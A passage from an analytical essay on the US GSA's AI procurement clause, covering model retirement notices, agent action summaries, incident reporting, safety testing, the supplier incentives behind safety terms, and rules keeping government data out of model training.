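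A supplier must tell the agency within seven days of discovering that a change has made a model less accurate or significantly weakened its safeguards. A supplier that doesn't look for such effects may therefore never have anything to report, and the agency could use a worse model for months.

Resellers can promise even less, because they don't control the models they sell. When the developer retires a model, a reseller only has to pass on the notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. Several changes can also arrive at once. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November 2026, and OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down the same day. An agency that relied on those tools to compare models would have had to replace its tests as well.

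For agents, a supplier must also provide a summary of the agent's actions, the sources it retrieved and the models it used, but only to the extent that the system records them. GSA warns that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary is still useful because it may show that an agent consulted an outdated regulation, even if nobody can tell why it chose that one.

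For incident reporting, the March draft used the definition of an incident from federal information security law, which is mainly about threats to data and computer systems. That definition covers a stolen database but would not normally cover a chatbot that confidently gives thousands of people the wrong deadline. In October GSA added a duty to report serious breaches of the clause within 72 hours, but a wrong answer doesn't necessarily breach the clause. The March draft did let agencies raise such problems with suppliers without classifying them as incidents, but agencies would have to detect the problems themselves.

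### Dangerous capabilities

The March draft contained no requirement to test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Will, Zava and Wiley don't mention one in their accounts of the October version either. The government may test for "safety" and any other factor it chooses, so an agency could run such tests itself, but few have the specialists or the classified knowledge to do it well.

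An ordinary agency also has little reason to ask for safety tests. If a model could help a terrorist, the risk is much the same whether or not the Department of Agriculture uses it to summarise reports. Testing would raise the department's price or delay its purchase, while the benefit would go to the public. As with the Chinese police contracts, the people at risk aren't party to the purchase. A single national requirement on developers would address the problem better than safety terms in thousands of contracts.

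OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. High-impact AI is AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. These duties fall on the agency, not the supplier, but GSA's March draft supported them by requiring suppliers to provide the information an agency needs for its assessment. This division is sensible because the agency knows how it will use the model. However, a senior AI official in the agency can waive the requirements, and the same official may be under orders to speed up adoption.

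The European Union's model contract clauses require much more of the supplier. A network of public buyers developed them with support from the European Commission and updated them in 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. The full version, for high-risk systems, makes the supplier manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach agreed levels of accuracy and robustness. A shorter version covers less risky systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use either version, so the clauses may appear in few contracts. GSA's clause has weaker safety terms but is mandatory for the contracts it covers.

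The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, so the EU contract clauses don't rely on each buyer to check for dangerous capabilities. A city that buys a chatbot can concentrate on whether it works for the city's residents.

### What makes a supplier agree

Any safety term costs the supplier something. A supplier that cares only about profit will accept the term if

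$$C < p\,\Pi$$

where $C$ is the cost of meeting the term and $\Pi$ is the profit from the sale. The remaining term, $p$, is how much refusing increases the supplier's chance of losing the sale. If a safety test costs 5 million dollars and the sale would earn 40 million, refusal has to add more than 12.5 percentage points to the risk of losing it. The total risk isn't what counts. A supplier that has a 20% chance of losing even if it agrees, and a 30% chance if it refuses, would save 5 million dollars by refusing and give up only 4 million in expected profit.

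An order to adopt AI quickly reduces $p$, the probability that an agency drops a supplier for refusing the test. Suppose that with plenty of time, there is a 50% chance the agency would do so. The supplier expects to lose 20 million dollars by refusing, so it agrees to the test. If the agency must install a model within a month and finding another supplier takes six, the chance might fall to 10%. The supplier then expects to lose only 4 million dollars by refusing, so it refuses. The deadline has weakened the safety terms, though the official who imposed it may not have intended this.

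Several rival domestic suppliers can make the government's threat to switch credible again, even under a mandate that excludes foreign ones. Ford's bid meant that GSA didn't need General Motors to agree to airbags. But competition also lowers prices. If it halves the supplier's profit to 20 million dollars, the risk of losing the contract must rise by 25 percentage points before the same test is worthwhile for the supplier. Rivals therefore help the government most when switching is quick and the contract is still valuable. They don't help if every supplier refuses the same term.

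Expensive safety terms are easier to obtain when agencies share a common clause. If a single test result satisfies ten agencies whose contracts are each worth 40 million dollars in profit, the cost is still 5 million dollars, but the profit at stake is 400 million. A 1.25-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing all ten contracts would then be enough to justify the cost. This is a good reason for GSA to set safety terms centrally instead of leaving each agency to negotiate its own. But a government-wide threat may be less believable, because refusing a major supplier's products would disrupt many offices at once.

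The buyer can also pay for the test through a higher price, which may be cheaper than a long search for a supplier willing to absorb the cost. GSA couldn't do this with cars in 1968 because of the price limit. An agency buying AI has a similar problem if it has a fixed budget and an order to cover as many staff as possible, since money spent on tests can't be spent on subscriptions.

The changes to GSA's clause fit this account fairly well. In April, Bradley (2026) expected existing suppliers to have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts, which would have been a strong threat. But the companies also had leverage, because the government wanted their products. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to many agencies, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Microsoft and Nvidia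 among the companies with major objections. By October, GSA had dropped or softened the terms the companies disliked most, including the ban on foreign components and most of the neutrality wording.

The 30-day comparison period and the seven-day notice remained nearly unchanged through all this. They place little burden on suppliers, and many developers already run old and new models in parallel for a while. This may show that agencies can easily get suppliers to promise what they would do anyway. The March draft has the same weakness, since it called mostly for "existing commercial documentation". To judge whether a safety term changes what suppliers do, an official would need to know what they did for private customers who never asked for it.

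### Checking that suppliers keep their promises

A supplier that accepts a term can still skip the work. It has a reason to comply only if

$$q\,(\Pi + L) > C$$

where $q$ is the chance that the agency both discovers the breach and ends the contract, and $L$ is any additional penalty. With no penalty, the 5 million dollar test again needs a probability above 12.5%. An agency that would discover 30% of breaches and act on 40% of those it found would fall just short, at 12%. It could improve its position by testing more or by becoming stricter about what it finds.

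In the October version, GSA capped a supplier's liability for the cost of removing its system at 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $100 million order, a supplier could therefore owe up to $25 million in addition to losing $40 million in profit. If it owed the full $25 million, the probability needed to make compliance worthwhile would fall to 7.7%. Actual removal costs could be much lower than the cap, particularly for a chatbot that staff can stop using.

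Some terms are much easier to check than others. An agency can find out whether a model gives correct answers by asking it questions. The March draft let the government keep its test questions secret, so a developer couldn't train a model specifically to answer them. But an agency can't reliably tell from a model's answers whether the supplier used government records to train another product, or deleted every backup. To check these terms, the agency depends largely on logs, audits and written statements from the supplier.

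Long supply chains make this harder. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to guarantee that the large AI developer behind its tool complied with every provision, even though it used that developer's model under standard terms it couldn't negotiate.

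GSA responded by asking less of such companies. The main supplier must now use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and can use their statements and records of its own checks to show compliance. Only subcontractors that handle government data must accept the clause's terms. This is fairer to the small company, but it can leave the agency relying on a promise from a firm that cannot inspect the model. Agencies could reduce this problem by requiring results directly from the developer, once for each model, and sharing them with every reseller's customers.

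Someone in the government has to read the test results. In early 2026, most posts in the Pentagon programme responsible for safe AI were vacant. A right to test at any time does not raise $q$ if an agency has no staff to use it, and suppliers can quite easily find out when that is the case.

### Keeping government data out of training

Both drafts of the clause banned suppliers from using government data to train models for other customers. Government data includes officials' prompts and the model's answers, and much of it concerns people who never agreed to share it with an AI company. Someone applying for disability benefits, for example, has to describe their health. If a developer trained a public model on the application, another user might be able to extract parts of it.

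The October version also defines "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works even if no single record is sensitive. For instance, a sudden rise in questions about one foreign port could suggest that officials are planning something there. When the contract ends, suppliers must delete the data, any models they fine-tuned on it, and the indexes and copies.

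These rules block one of the ways adoption can improve AI. Chinese facial recognition companies released more commercial software after gaining access to police video, and under GSA's terms they would have had to give up both the video and anything they had trained on it. The loss is probably smaller for language models, because training on users' conversations has so far improved their convenience more than their capability. Specialised government work may be an exception. If no public text shows how experienced staff resolve a difficult pension claim, records of their corrections could teach a model something it can't learn elsewhere.

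The March draft would also limit learning by using, because a supplier could use bug reports and other feedback containing confidential government data only to perform the contract under which it received them. Suppose a model miscalculates a veteran's pension and an official sends the conversation to the supplier. The supplier could correct the error for that department, but could not use the conversation to improve the model for a state pension office with the same problem.

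Agencies can recover part of this without releasing anyone's records. Staff could reproduce the error with an invented veteran and send that example to the developer, which could use it for every customer. This takes work, and an invented case may miss the unusual combination of facts that caused the error, but the agency would often want such a case anyway to check that the next version fixes the error.

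The March draft also let a contracting officer authorise other uses of the data in writing. An agency could then bargain with data as well as money, as Chinese police forces apparently could with their video. For example, an American agency could offer carefully anonymised records in return for a safety test that the supplier would otherwise refuse. If the records were worth 3 million dollars to the supplier in the earlier example, its net cost would fall from 5 million to 2 million, and it would agree even if refusing added only 6 points to its risk of losing the sale. But anonymised records can sometimes be traced back to individuals, who would bear the privacy risk, so the agency should take that risk into account when deciding whether to offer them.

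Deletion can also make mistakes harder to investigate. NASA's engineers kept failed chips so they could trace later faults to their source. A citizen may learn that a benefit decision was wrong only after the contract has ended and the supplier has deleted the customised model that influenced the decision. GSA allows agencies to direct otherwise in writing, so an agency could require the supplier to hand over a sealed copy of each version before deleting its own. The agency could then repeat the decision and check whether the model was at fault, without letting the supplier keep the data.
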